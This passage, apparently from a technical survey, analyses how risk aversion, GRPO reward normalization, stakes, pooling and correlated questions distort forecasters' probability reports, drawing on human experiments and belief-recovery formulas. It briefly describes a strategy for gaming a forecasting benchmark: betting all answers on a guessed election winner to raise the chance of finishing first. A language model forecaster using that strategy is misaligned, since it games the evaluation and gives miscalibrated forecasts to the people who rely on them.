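In the main evaluation, the untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731, and giving every option the same probability had a loss of 0.771. Training with the division therefore made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's, and with the logarithmic reward they were slightly worse than uniform forecasts.

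Under the quadratic reward, about half of the gap in Brier loss comes from unusable forecasts, which Ye and colleagues gave the worst possible loss of 2. When these forecasts are excluded, the losses are about 0.71 with the division and 0.67 without it. The two models trained on the logarithmic score had similar numbers of unusable forecasts, so their gap of 0.092 is better evidence of a difference in the probabilities themselves.

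Ye and colleagues still found significantly worse scores with the division when they compared only questions on which both models gave usable forecasts. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p-values of 0.099 and 0.114). The division mostly harmed calibration, and the reports were too sharp. The study's confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. The theorem also assumes that the same evidence is available on every attempt, whereas these models could find different articles each time. The experiment supports the prediction about the kind of error but does not test the formula exactly.

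### Groups of two and contests between forecasters

With two attempts, dividing by the spread gives the better-scoring report an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however close their scores were. Gao and colleagues note that this normalization keeps only the sign of the difference in rewards. On a yes/no question, the higher report scores better if the event happens, and the lower one scores better if it doesn't. The higher report's expected advantage is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the event, regardless of how far apart the two reports are.

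Forecasting competitions that reward only the winner create the same incentive for people. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

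Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model a forecaster who cares both about her proper score and about beating a rival. They find that she should typically exaggerate her probabilities toward 0 or 1, though caring about the score itself gives her a reason not to exaggerate too far. Standard GRPO with a group of two removes that reason, because how much one score beats the other by has no effect. The rival is also a sample from the same model, so its reports become more extreme as the model's do.

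Real competitors plan around their rivals. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest, who modeled what other entrants were likely to submit and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Their remedy is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to her score minus the average of the others' scores, so she maximizes that chance by maximizing her expected score. For two forecasters with quadratic scores s₁ and s₂, the first wins with probability (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster believes she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. Removing the division by the spread from GRPO has a similar effect, since an attempt's credit then depends on how far its score is from the group average.

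### When subtracting the mean creates a contest

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if each attempt's reward depends on that attempt alone. Gao and colleagues' main theorem covers rewards that also depend on the rest of the group, such as bonuses for variety. An attempt that lowers the others' rewards also lowers the group mean and so raises its own advantage, an effect Gao and colleagues call a tournament. In a group of n, GRPO therefore gives an attempt's effect on the others' total reward a weight of −1/(n−1), whereas maximizing the group's average reward requires a weight of +1.

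They tested it by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer opinion surveys in the same proportions as the people of a given country. The reward was twice the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, minus the fraction of the model's other attempts that gave it too. In a group of two, both attempts get the same penalty, so subtracting the mean cancels it and the more popular answer always gets the higher reward.

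Training without dividing rewards by their spread raised the squared distance between the model's answers and the country's from 0.197 to 0.491. Adding the division made little difference (0.508). When each attempt instead received credit for its effect on the group's average reward, the distance fell to 0.081. Larger groups reduced GRPO's distance, but it was still 0.179 with eight attempts per group.

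## Stake size and pooling over many questions

Dividing rewards by their spread within a group distorts reports because it changes the scale by different amounts for different outcomes. Multiplying every payment by the same stake, or adding the same bonus to every payment, does not affect a risk-neutral forecaster's report. Either change may make a risk-averse forecaster's report more or less honest, depending on her utility function.

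### A larger stake or a fixed bonus

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller derive both effects from their earlier theorem that a forecaster shades more if her coefficient of absolute risk aversion is higher at every score. Paying a forecaster b times her score s is equivalent to paying s itself to someone whose utility is u(bs). That person's coefficient of absolute risk aversion at s is

$$-\,\frac{b\,u''(bs)}{u'(bs)}=\frac{R(bs)}{s},\qquad R(x)=-\,\frac{x\,u''(x)}{u'(x)} .$$

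R is *relative risk aversion*, which measures how much a person dislikes gambles over a fixed proportion of her money. If R rises with the amount of money, a larger stake raises the coefficient at every score, so the forecaster shades her report more. If R falls as money increases, a larger stake makes her shade it less, and if R is constant, the stake makes no difference.

A bonus moves every payment to a higher point on the same utility curve. The forecaster therefore shades her report less if her absolute risk aversion falls as she gets more money, and more if it rises.

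| Utility function | Effect of a larger stake | Effect of a larger bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (constant relative risk aversion) | None | Less shading |
| Exponential (constant absolute risk aversion) | More shading | None |
| Quadratic (both rise with money) | More shading | More shading |

With square-root utility and a belief of 0.9, our forecaster reports 0.834 under the quadratic score whether the top payment is a dollar or a thousand dollars. If the top payment is a dollar and the client adds a bonus that he pays whatever the outcome, she reports 0.876 with a one-dollar bonus and 0.897 with a ten-dollar bonus. With other utility functions, a bonus can move her report further from her belief. If her marginal utility is proportional to 2 − x, where x is her total payment in dollars, a 50-cent bonus lowers her report from 0.843 to 0.808.

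The top row of the table assumes her utility depends only on what the client pays her. If it depends on her total wealth, her savings act as a bonus, and the stake matters again because her savings are smaller relative to a larger stake. With square-root utility and savings of ten dollars, she reports 0.897 when the stake is one dollar, 0.876 when it is ten and 0.844 when it is a hundred.

The stake also matters in prediction markets. An automated market maker can trade with anyone at prices based on the logarithmic score. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, citing Pennock (2006), interpret b as the market's liquidity. When b is larger, a given purchase moves the price less. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that more liquidity may therefore lead to more shading, depending on the traders' attitudes to risk.

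### Bickel's ceiling on the stake

Under exponential utility, the report depends on the product ab, which is the stake b divided by the forecaster's risk tolerance, 1/a. Risk tolerance is measured in the same units as the payments. Someone with a risk tolerance of $10,000 would be roughly indifferent between accepting and declining a coin toss that could win her $10,000 or lose her $5,000.

Bickel calculates how large the stake can be if the shift is to stay below 0.03, reasoning that people may not be able to assess their own beliefs more precisely than that. Under the logarithmic score, the stake should be less than about 0.14 times the risk tolerance for two outcomes and 0.075 times for four, or $1,400 and $750 for a risk tolerance of $10,000. These limits are for the worst case, so most beliefs would shift by less.

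The forecaster can lose more than her stake. If the stake is $1,400 and she gives a probability of 1% to something that then happens, she gets about $6,400 less than if she had correctly reported certainty.

For the quadratic score on a yes/no question, the shift is never more than 0.096ab, so a stake of up to 0.31 of risk tolerance ($3,100 in this example) keeps it below 0.03. But if the client pays the largest stake allowed under each rule, the logarithmic score rewards knowledge more. A forecaster who moves from a report of one half to a correct report of certainty then earns an extra $970, compared with $775 under the quadratic score.

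A small stake doesn't help if the forecaster, like the umbrella seller, has other income that depends on the event. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is one half, has a risk tolerance of $10,000, and will earn $5,000 more if it rains. As the stake shrinks toward zero, her report approaches 0.378 under any strictly proper rule. At a stake of $1,400 under the logarithmic score, she reports 0.392, so reducing the stake moves her report slightly further from her true belief.

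### Paying the total, the average or one question at random

Risk aversion doesn't necessarily matter less when a forecaster answers a hundred questions instead of one. The law of large numbers makes the average result of many independent bets more predictable, but the standard deviation of the total grows in proportion to the square root of the number of bets. Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), called it a fallacy to think that risk shrinks over many bets because good and bad luck even out. His examples were the claim that an insurance company reduces its risk by insuring more ships, and people who refuse a favorable bet but would accept a long series of them.

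With exponential utility and independent questions, summing the scores gives no relief at all. If the client pays the total of N scores, the forecaster minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-a\sum_j s_j}\right]=\prod_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-a s_j}\right].$$

Each factor on the right depends on her report for only one question, so she reports as she would if that question were the only one. With a belief of 0.9, the logarithmic score and ab = 1, she reports 0.75 on every question, however many there are.

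This result holds only for exponential and linear utility. *Additive consistency of risk measures* (2013) studies preferences for which adding the same independent gamble to two options never changes which one a person prefers. Among the preferences that combine a utility function with a distortion of probabilities, only those with exponential or linear utility and undistorted probabilities have this property.

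For other utility functions, the remaining questions can affect each report much as a cash bonus would. With square-root utility and the quadratic score, a forecaster who is paid the total for eleven questions reports about 0.896 on each, compared with 0.834 when there is only one question. She earns about $9.10 on average from the other ten questions, and the client could get nearly the same effect by giving her that amount in cash.

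The income effect depends on the questions adding to her wealth, and bets that can lose money may not do so. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, disagreed with Samuelson and gave examples of expected-utility maximizers who would reject one bet but accept many. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* finds that people whose absolute risk aversion falls with wealth accept N favorable bets only if their wealth is above a threshold that rises with N.

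Paying the average helps under exponential utility because it reduces the stake on each question from b to b/N. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove the general rule for the guaranteed amount a person with exponential utility would accept in place of a gamble. Multiplying the gamble by a constant c multiplies that amount by c and also multiplies the risk coefficient by c. With c = 1/N and the logarithmic score, the tempering power becomes

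$$\frac{1}{1+ab/N}.$$

With ten questions, this power is 0.91, and a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of 0.88. With a hundred questions, the report is 0.898. The client could get the same reports from a single question by cutting the stake to a tenth or a hundredth.

Experimenters sometimes draw one question at random and pay only for that one. If each question is equally likely to be drawn, the forecaster's expected utility is

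$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[u(b\,s_j)\big].$$

Each term again depends on one report. The factor 1/N multiplies utility rather than money, so it doesn't reduce the curvature she faces. Any expected-utility maximizer therefore shades each report as much as she would if the client had asked only that question and paid the full stake.

| Client pays (belief 0.9, ab = 1) | One question | Ten independent questions | Ten questions that all resolve the same way |
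|---|---|---|---|
| Total logarithmic score | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.750 | 0.881 | 0.750 |
| One question at random | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Ten questions that always resolve the same way amount to one question. If the client pays the total, the stake on that question is ten times as large, and the forecaster shades her report much more. Paying the average only brings the stake back to that of a single question. Paying for one randomly chosen question prevents the forecaster from hedging by using her payment on one question to offset a loss on another, so correlation has no effect. It doesn't reduce shading on each question, however.

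Random payment does change the reports of a forecaster who maximizes CVaR. Her possible payments then have the same distribution as the pool of individual scores in the earlier section on CVaR, so she caps her confident reports.

### CVaR of a total over many questions

A forecaster who maximizes the CVaR of her total score benefits from having more questions. Suppose she answers N independent questions. On each, she assigns the same probability p > 1/2 to the likelier outcome and gives the same report q > 1/2 for it. A *miss* is a question on which the less likely outcome occurs. Under a symmetric rule, every miss lowers her total by the same amount, the score gap D(q), so her worst totals are those with the most misses, whatever q she chooses.

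Let T be the average number of misses in the worst fraction α of cases, and let s(q) be the score for a question that isn't a miss. Her CVaR is

$$N\,s(q)-T\,D(q).$$

This is N times the expected score of someone who believes each question has a T/N chance of being a miss. If the rule is strictly proper, her best report is therefore the larger of 1 − T/N and one half. For a single question, this is the formula from the earlier section.

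The number of misses has mean N(1−p) and standard deviation √(Np(1−p)), and for large N it approximately follows a normal distribution. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give the average of a normal distribution's tail. It lies k standard deviations from the mean, where k is the height of the standard normal curve at the edge of the tail, divided by the tail's probability. This gives

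$$T\approx N(1-p)+k\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)},\qquad p-q\approx k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} .$$

The constant k is 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. The result does not depend on the form of the scoring rule, so it holds for the quadratic score and every other symmetric, strictly proper rule. The table compares the approximation with reports calculated from the exact distribution of misses.

| Questions (belief 0.9) | Exact report, α = 0.5 | Approximation, α = 0.5 | Exact report, α = 0.1 | Approximation, α = 0.1 |
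|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| 1,000 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

A forecaster whose belief is 0.9 would report 0.8 on a single question at α = 0.5, and 0.5 at α = 0.1. Halving this gap between belief and report takes four times as many questions. To bring it below 0.01, the client needs about 570 questions at α = 0.5 and about 2,800 at α = 0.1. Her reports are the same whether the client pays on the total score or the average, so the improvement comes from adding questions rather than from lowering the stake.

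Pooling also shrinks the flat zone around one half. At α = 0.5, the zone runs from 0.25 to 0.75 for a single question but only from about 0.46 to 0.54 for a hundred similar ones.

The questions need not all have the same probability. Under the quadratic score, the same normal approximation gives a shift on question j of about

$$\frac{k}{\sigma}\;p_j(1-p_j)\,D_j ,$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the total score and Dⱼ is the score gap on that question. This has the same form as the approximation for slight risk aversion under exponential utility, with k/σ in place of a. On a large batch of independent questions, a CVaR forecaster therefore behaves like a mildly risk-averse exponential one. For a hundred questions at a belief of 0.9 and α = 0.5, the equivalent risk coefficient is about 0.35, and it falls as the batch grows.

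When the objective uses the tail of the pooled individual scores, however, adding more questions of the same kinds doesn't raise the cap on confident reports, so it doesn't reduce the distortion.

### Correlated questions

The square-root result depends on successes on some questions offsetting misses on others. If an election affects all the questions, a bad outcome can cause many misses at once.

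Suppose an election has two equally likely results. Each question has a 95% chance of resolving yes after the first result and an 85% chance after the second. Once the result is known, the questions are independent. Before the election, the forecaster's belief on each question is 0.9, and the correlation between any two questions is only 0.028. With a very large number of questions, almost all of the worst half of cases follow the second result, when about 15% of questions resolve no. At α = 0.5 her report therefore approaches 0.85 and stays there however many questions the client adds. With a thousand independent questions, it would already be 0.892.

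If the correlation between every pair of questions is ρ, the standard deviation of the share of misses is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)} .$$

The second term in the parentheses approaches zero as N grows, leaving only ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of misses varies as much over an unlimited number of questions as over ten independent ones. The normal approximation may also fail when questions are correlated. In the election example, multiplying this standard deviation by k would predict a shift of 0.04 instead of 0.05. The formula 1 − T/N still holds if T comes from the true distribution of misses and the questions are interchangeable.

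Correlation between questions also lets a risk-seeking forecaster gamble. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a forecaster in 2023 answering many questions about American politics in 2025 who thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. If she wants to finish first on a benchmark, her best strategy may be to guess the winner and make all her other forecasts as if that guess were right. She then does extremely well half the time and fails completely the other half, which gives her a much better chance of finishing first than calibrated forecasts would.

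### Rescaling rewards in training

Under exponential utility, the number that multiplies every reward in training acts as a stake. Jiang and colleagues used β = 2 with rewards of 0 and 1. With rewards of 0 and 10, they would have needed β = 0.2 for the same best policy.

Discounting has a similar effect. Many reinforcement-learning objectives multiply a reward received t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Hau and colleagues show that the effective risk coefficient under exponential utility shrinks by the same factor. Suppose γ = 0.9, ab = 1, and a model with a belief of 0.9 is scored with the logarithmic score. It reports 0.75 on an immediate question, but 0.836 on an independent question whose reward comes ten steps later.

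Fixed rescaling has no effect under best-of-n, as under CVaR, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the highest of n scores by ten. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that CVaR is a *coherent* risk measure but the exponential measure is not. All coherent risk measures scale in proportion to the gamble. Standard GRPO divides by the group's spread, which also cancels any fixed rescaling, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator.

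Hau and colleagues consider the exponential measure often impractical because its results depend on scale. They also study *entropic value-at-risk*, which does not have this problem. Under this measure, the adversary from the earlier sections can alter the belief freely up to a fixed amount of relative entropy. With a limit of 0.105, a forecaster who believes 0.9 reports about 0.74 under any symmetric, strictly proper rule, whatever the stake. A trainer who used this measure would have to lower the limit to reduce the distortion, because shrinking the rewards would not change it.

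These results hold only if the trainer rescales the whole objective. If the objective includes a KL penalty, multiplying only the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty's weight by ten. This could change the reports of a model trained on CVaR, because the penalty would keep it less close to its original behavior.

Under exponential utility, shrinking only the forecasting score can move the best report further from the model's actual probability. The model in the earlier example assigns its answer a 70% chance of being right and receives 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. At a = b = 1, its best report is 0.481. If the trainer divides only the logarithmic score by ten, the best report falls to 0.465, because the model still has a reason to understate its confidence as insurance against missing the reward for correctness.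 If the trainer divides the whole reward by ten, the best report rises to 0.664.

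## What experiments with people have found

A forecaster who reports 0.84 may believe 0.84, or she may believe 0.9 and lower her report. To tell these apart, experimenters can ask about dice rolls, because they can calculate the probability the subject should believe.

Armantier and Treich (2010; journal version 2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested the quadratic score with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each student considered 30 events, such as two ten-sided dice producing a number from 1 to 25, and for each event picked one row from a table of 149. A row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the quadratic score, so picking a row amounted to reporting a probability. The middle row paid the same either way. The experimenter then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid each student according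 to the row they had picked for that event.

### Raising the payment tenfold

Three groups of 43, 43 and 48 students differed only in how the experimenters paid them. The control group could earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. The second group's payments were ten times as large, and its top payment slightly exceeded a month's average starting salary for a graduate. The third group used the second group's payment table and imagined that the payments were real, but received a flat 3,000 francs.

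Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. The table below shows each curve's values for the events whose probabilities were easiest to work out, next to the reports that square-root utility would produce.

| True probability | Square-root utility | Control group | Ten times the payment | Imagined payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
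| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Square-root utility fits the control group's reports closely, but it also predicts that the size of the payments makes no difference. The second group, which was offered larger payments, shaded its reports much further toward 0.5. At a true probability of 0.9, a student in that group who reported 0.67 instead of 0.9 earned about 4,000 francs less if the event happened and about 14,400 more if it didn't. This insurance cost her about 2,100 francs on average, or $4.70.

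Exponential utility instead overstates the change. If we choose the risk coefficient to match the control group's report of 0.84, it predicts a report of 0.61 at ten times the payment. The actual report of 0.67 lies between the two predictions, and Armantier and Treich conclude that their students' relative risk aversion rose with income from the experiment.

That conclusion depends on leaving out the students' other money. A student with constant relative risk aversion of about 6.2 over a total that includes another 28,000 francs ($62) would report about 0.84 at the lower payment and 0.67 at the higher one. Two adjustable numbers can easily fit two reports, so this shows only that constant relative risk aversion over total wealth remains possible.

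The most confident reports show the same pattern. Two of the ten easy events had true probabilities of 3% and 5%, so a student reporting honestly would have made two reports below 6.7% and none above 93.3%. Students made an average of 1.07 reports beyond those limits in the control group, 0.02 when the payment was ten times as large, and 2.12 when payments were imagined.

Higher payments reduced mistakes but increased shading. Students whose payments were imagined shaded their reports the least, but they ranked neighboring events in the wrong order 1.70 times on average, compared with 1.09 in the control group and 0.95 in the high-payment group. Other experiments may not show this trade-off. Armantier and Treich note that Sonnemans and Offerman (2004) found no difference between paying by the quadratic score and paying a flat fee, and they caution that the payments in their own experiment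 were larger than in most laboratory studies.

### The direction of the shift under any proper rule

Armantier and Treich also prove which way a risk-averse forecaster shifts her report under any smooth, strictly proper rule for a yes/no event, symmetric or not. Write S₁(q) for her payment if the event happens and S₀(q) for her payment if it doesn't. If she starts from an honest report and raises it slightly, her expected utility changes at a rate of

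$$p(1-p)\,G''(p)\,\big[u'(S_1(p))-u'(S_0(p))\big].$$

If an honest report would pay her more when the event happens than when it doesn't, the bracket is negative, because marginal utility falls with money. Because her utility is concave, her expected utility has a single peak, so her best report is below her belief. If an honest report would pay her less when the event happens, her best report is above her belief.

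Her reports therefore move toward the report that makes the two payments equal. Under some rules, no such report exists because one outcome always pays more, and her reports then shift in the same direction for every belief except certainty.

The result also covers outside stakes, because a bonus that depends on the event adds to one of the payments. Armantier and Treich gave other groups a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Reports on likely events fell, as the theory predicted. The point at which reports matched the true probability fell only to 0.43 with the smaller bonus, where the theory predicted 0.25, and to 0.39 with the larger, where the theory predicted no such point.

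### Other explanations for reports near one half

Curved utility is only one possible reason for central reports. People may weight probabilities nonlinearly, misunderstand the scoring rule, or not bother to be exact when exactness earns them little. The three explanations make different predictions about the changes in the Burkina Faso experiment:

| Explanation | Ten times the payment | Imagined instead of real high payments | Same probability, harder description |
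|---|---|---|---|
| Curved utility, with rising relative risk aversion | More shading | Less shading | No change |
| Probability weighting alone | No change | No change | No change |
| Confusion about the table | No change or less shading | No change or more shading | No change |
| Weak incentives | Less shading | More shading | Possibly more shading |
| What happened | More shading | Less shading | More shading |

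Probability weighting is hard to rule out with the control group alone. Carvalho showed that a forecaster who treats small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller, will report her *decision weights* instead of her beliefs. Armantier and Treich's curve has the same mathematical form as a weighting function that Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998.

Probability weighting may explain some of the shading at both payment levels, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, because a person with linear utility and fixed decision weights would give the same report at any payment. The students' reports responded less to the true probability when the payment was higher. Where the control group's curve crossed the true probability, near one half, its slope was 0.74, so a 10-point rise in the true probability raised the report by about 7 points. At ten times the payment, the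 slope was 0.29.

The slope was 0.90 with imagined payments and 0.29 with real ones. Confusion about the table probably doesn't explain this difference, because the second and third groups used the same table and confusion should have affected them about equally. The unexplained variation in reports was smallest in the high-payment group, whose reports were closest to one half. This is evidence against random mistakes as the explanation, although they can also pull average reports toward the middle, because a report of 90% has more room to fall than to rise.

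Reports moved away from the truth when the payment was ten times as large, though they should have moved toward it if weak incentives were the cause of the errors. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973) points out that proper scoring rules inevitably have flat maxima, which means that small departures from the truth barely lower the expected score. In the control group, a student who reported 0.6 for an event with a 70% chance lost 40 francs (9 cents) on average, and one who chose the middle row lost 160. Anyone who found the calculation tedious might have settled for a row near the middle, but at ten times the payment, that choice lost ten times as much money.

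Curved utility has trouble explaining the final column of the table. Armantier and Treich described each probability in three ways: as a range of numbers, as a range for the sum of the two dice, and as a coin toss that selected one of two ranges. A student who knows the probability and maximizes expected utility should give the same report for all three descriptions. In the control group, the slope was 0.74 for the range of numbers, 0.49 for the sum and 0.56 for the coin toss.

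Armantier and Treich suggest that the students disliked unclear odds (*ambiguity aversion*). But some students may not have known the probabilities. Someone who can't work out the chance that two dice add up to between 2 and 6 might honestly believe it is nearer one half than the true 25%. The slopes also differed when the payments were imaginary (0.90, 0.71 and 0.72), so at least part of the difference probably had nothing to do with money.

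The experiment is therefore good evidence that payments cause shading, but a client could not attribute all the shading he sees to risk aversion, because some of it would remain if he paid nothing for accuracy.

### Estimating beliefs and risk attitudes together

Dice are useful for testing the theory, but a client usually asks about events whose probabilities nobody can calculate. He then has to infer both the forecaster's belief and her attitude to risk, which he cannot do from her report alone.

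In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2014) use data from a controlled experiment to estimate subjects' risk attitudes and beliefs jointly, then adjust the reports for the estimated risk attitudes. This works if subjects make some choices that depend on their utility function but not on the unknown belief, such as choices between gambles with stated odds. A related working paper, Andersen and Fountain (2009), used joint estimation for beliefs about three future events and one fact.

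According to Armantier and Treich, subjects in an earlier version of the 2014 paper could earn up to $100, and rising relative risk aversion described them best, as it did in the other experiment with large payments. However, joint estimation relies on the chosen model of risk. If a subject also weights probabilities and the model leaves this out, some of the resulting error will end up in the estimate of her belief.

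### Extreme reports in a repeated game

Some experiments have found extreme forecasts rather than forecasts shaded toward 50%. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had pairs of students repeatedly play a game in which each chose green or red, and used the quadratic score to pay them for forecasting their opponent's next choice. The forecasts were often close to 0 or 100% and changed sharply from round to round. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller report that players chose the best response to their own forecasts about 75% of the time, which suggests that the forecasts reflected real beliefs.

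If the players' forecasts were their true beliefs, those beliefs were inaccurate. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, looked at rounds 6 to 10 for seven of the pairs. One side chose green 56% of the time and the other 43%, yet the players' forecasts were on average 24 percentage points away from 50% and had almost no correlation with what their opponents did.

Palfrey and Wang showed these games to 48 Princeton students, who saw each pair's first five rounds and then forecast the next five, one at a time. The students were split equally among three scoring rules, each of which paid at most a dollar per forecast: the quadratic score, a logarithmic score that paid 1 + 0.45 ln q dollars, and an improper linear rule that paid q dollars, where q was the probability the student had given to the choice actually made. Reports had to lie between 10% and 90%. Each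 student earned $17 to $35 in total.

| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50%, in percentage points | 16.4 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| Share of reports at 10% or 90% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| Correlation with actual choices | 0.135 | 0.085 | −0.085 |

The observers' reports under the two proper rules had some predictive value, and Palfrey and Wang conclude that these rules elicit better-calibrated forecasts than the linear rule does. In an extra treatment with the quadratic score and no limits on reports, observers' forecasts averaged 23.8 points from 50%, almost the same as the players', so people made extreme forecasts even when they weren't playing the game.

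Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest instead that the players may be badly calibrated and overreact to recent moves. If the players were risk-averse, those who reported extreme probabilities may have held even more extreme beliefs, and shading would hide part of the overreaction. The linear rule might then elicit more truthful reports, since someone with logarithmic utility reports honestly under it.

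The reports under the linear rule are hard to reconcile with risk neutrality. A risk-neutral observer would always report 10% or 90% unless she thought the two choices equally likely, but only a third of the reports were at those limits. Logarithmic utility could explain the reports in between, as could a habit of stating one's belief regardless of the payoffs.

Curved utility does not easily explain the six-point gap between the two proper rules in reports' average distance from 50%. With logarithmic utility for each payment and a belief of 0.9, an observer would report 0.784 under the quadratic rule and 0.773 under Palfrey and Wang's logarithmic rule. With square-root utility, the reports would be 0.834 and 0.819. These differences are only one or two points. The logarithmic rule was also the only one that could cost an observer money, with a loss of 3.6 cents for a wrong report of 90%.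 A dislike of even tiny losses might explain why so few observers gave reports at the limits.

The correlations are also evidence against treating the linear reports as the true beliefs. Shading moves an observer's reports closer together but keeps them in the same order, so it should not turn a slightly negative correlation between forecasts and outcomes into a positive one. But with only 16 observers per rule, the negative correlation may be due to chance.

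Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller are right about the direction of the bias if the players were risk-averse, but the size of the hidden overreaction is uncertain. If the top payment is a dollar, a forecaster with exponential utility would have to value a coin toss for a dollar at only 34 cents to report a belief of 0.9 as 0.8. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller cite experiments by Holt and Laury that found significant risk aversion even for small gambles. But Armantier and Treich list Nyarko and Schotter among the researchers who kept payments small, a common way to limit the effects of risk aversion. If some players were risk-seeking, their reports would be more extreme than their beliefs.

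Observers' forecasts can also be too moderate. Palfrey and Wang describe a study by Huck and Weizsäcker (2002) in which observers predicted how often other people would choose one lottery over another. Their forecasts were closer to 50% than the actual frequencies, and the method of eliciting them made no significant difference. A bias caused by curved utility should vary with the payment method, so this one probably had another cause.

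Varying the payment, as Armantier and Treich did, would help settle the dispute over the game. If risk aversion leads players to report less extreme probabilities than they believe, players who earn ten times as much for their forecasts should report probabilities closer to one half, and players who earn a flat fee should report more extreme ones.

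## Recovering beliefs from distorted reports

A client who knows that a forecaster distorts her reports may still be able to work out what she believes. This depends more on whether different beliefs lead to different reports than on how far her reports are from her beliefs.

### Working backwards under exponential utility

By the marginal-utility condition, each reported probability is proportional to the belief multiplied by marginal utility at the resulting score. The client sees the report, so he can calculate every score it could earn and divide out the marginal utilities. For the logarithmic score and exponential utility, this gives

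$$p_i=\frac{q_i^{\,1+ab}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,1+ab}} .$$

At ab = 1 he squares the reports and rescales them. A report of 0.75 becomes 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 0.9. For the quadratic score, the formula is

$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{ab\,q_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{ab\,q_j}} .$$

If the forecaster reports 0.8 at ab = 1, the two numerators are 0.8 × e^0.8 = 1.780 and 0.2 × e^0.2 = 0.244, so her belief is 0.879.

Both formulas require the risk coefficient. The table shows what the client would infer about a forecaster whose belief is 0.9 and whose true ab is 1.

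| Assumed ab | Logarithmic score, report 0.750 | Quadratic score, report 0.825 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| 0.5 | 0.839 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.945 |

Under either rule, the remaining error in log-odds is proportional to the difference between the assumed coefficient and the true one. A correction therefore brings the log-odds closer to the truth only if the assumed coefficient is less than twice the true one. A risk-neutral forecaster has a true coefficient of zero, so correcting her report always makes the estimate worse. For example, if she honestly reports 0.9 under the logarithmic score and the client assumes ab = 1, he infers 0.988.

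An elicitor can estimate a forecaster's risk-aversion coefficient by asking about the same event at two stakes and paying for one of the two reports at random. Suppose she reports 0.75 when the stake b is 1 and 0.675 when b is 2. Under the logarithmic score, the reciprocal of the report's log-odds is a straight-line function of the stake. Here it is 0.910 at the first stake and 1.365 at the second, so it would be 0.455 at a stake of zero. That corresponds to log-odds of 2.20, or a belief of 0.9. The method assumes that she has exponential utility, and it needs precise reports because small errors change the slope of the line.

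### Reports that fit many beliefs

A large distortion can still be reversible. Under the quadratic score, the report of the risk-seeking forecaster with c = 3 jumps from 0.071 to 0.929 as her belief passes one half, but she never gives the same report for two different beliefs. If she reports 0.95, her belief is 0.561, and if she reports 0.96, it is 0.603.

Even when every belief has its own report, rounding can make the belief impossible to recover. Under the logarithmic score at c = 0.9, for example, a forecaster who rounds to whole percentages reports 100% for every belief above about 0.63. At c = 1, even an unrounded report reveals only which outcome she thinks most likely.

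Under CVaR, only some reports identify a single belief. At α = 0.5, a report of 0.8 implies a belief of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, but a report of 0.5 is consistent with any belief from 0.25 to 0.75. If the report for three outcomes is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the client can infer that the third outcome has a probability of 0.1, but only that the other two have probabilities of at least 0.2 each and 0.9 in total.

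Moving the safe report can uncover some of the hidden beliefs. If the client adds 1 to the quadratic score whenever the event happens, the safe report becomes zero. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 and α = 0.5 then reports 0.4, from which the client can recover 0.7. Beliefs of one half or less now produce a report of zero, so for an unlikely event the client should instead add the 1 when the event does not happen. When α is below one half, some beliefs stay hidden under any such change. At α = 0.3, a forecaster with any belief from 0.3 to 0.7 judges each report by the lower of its two payments. Her belief does not affect how she ranks the reports, so no scoring rule can reveal it from a single question.

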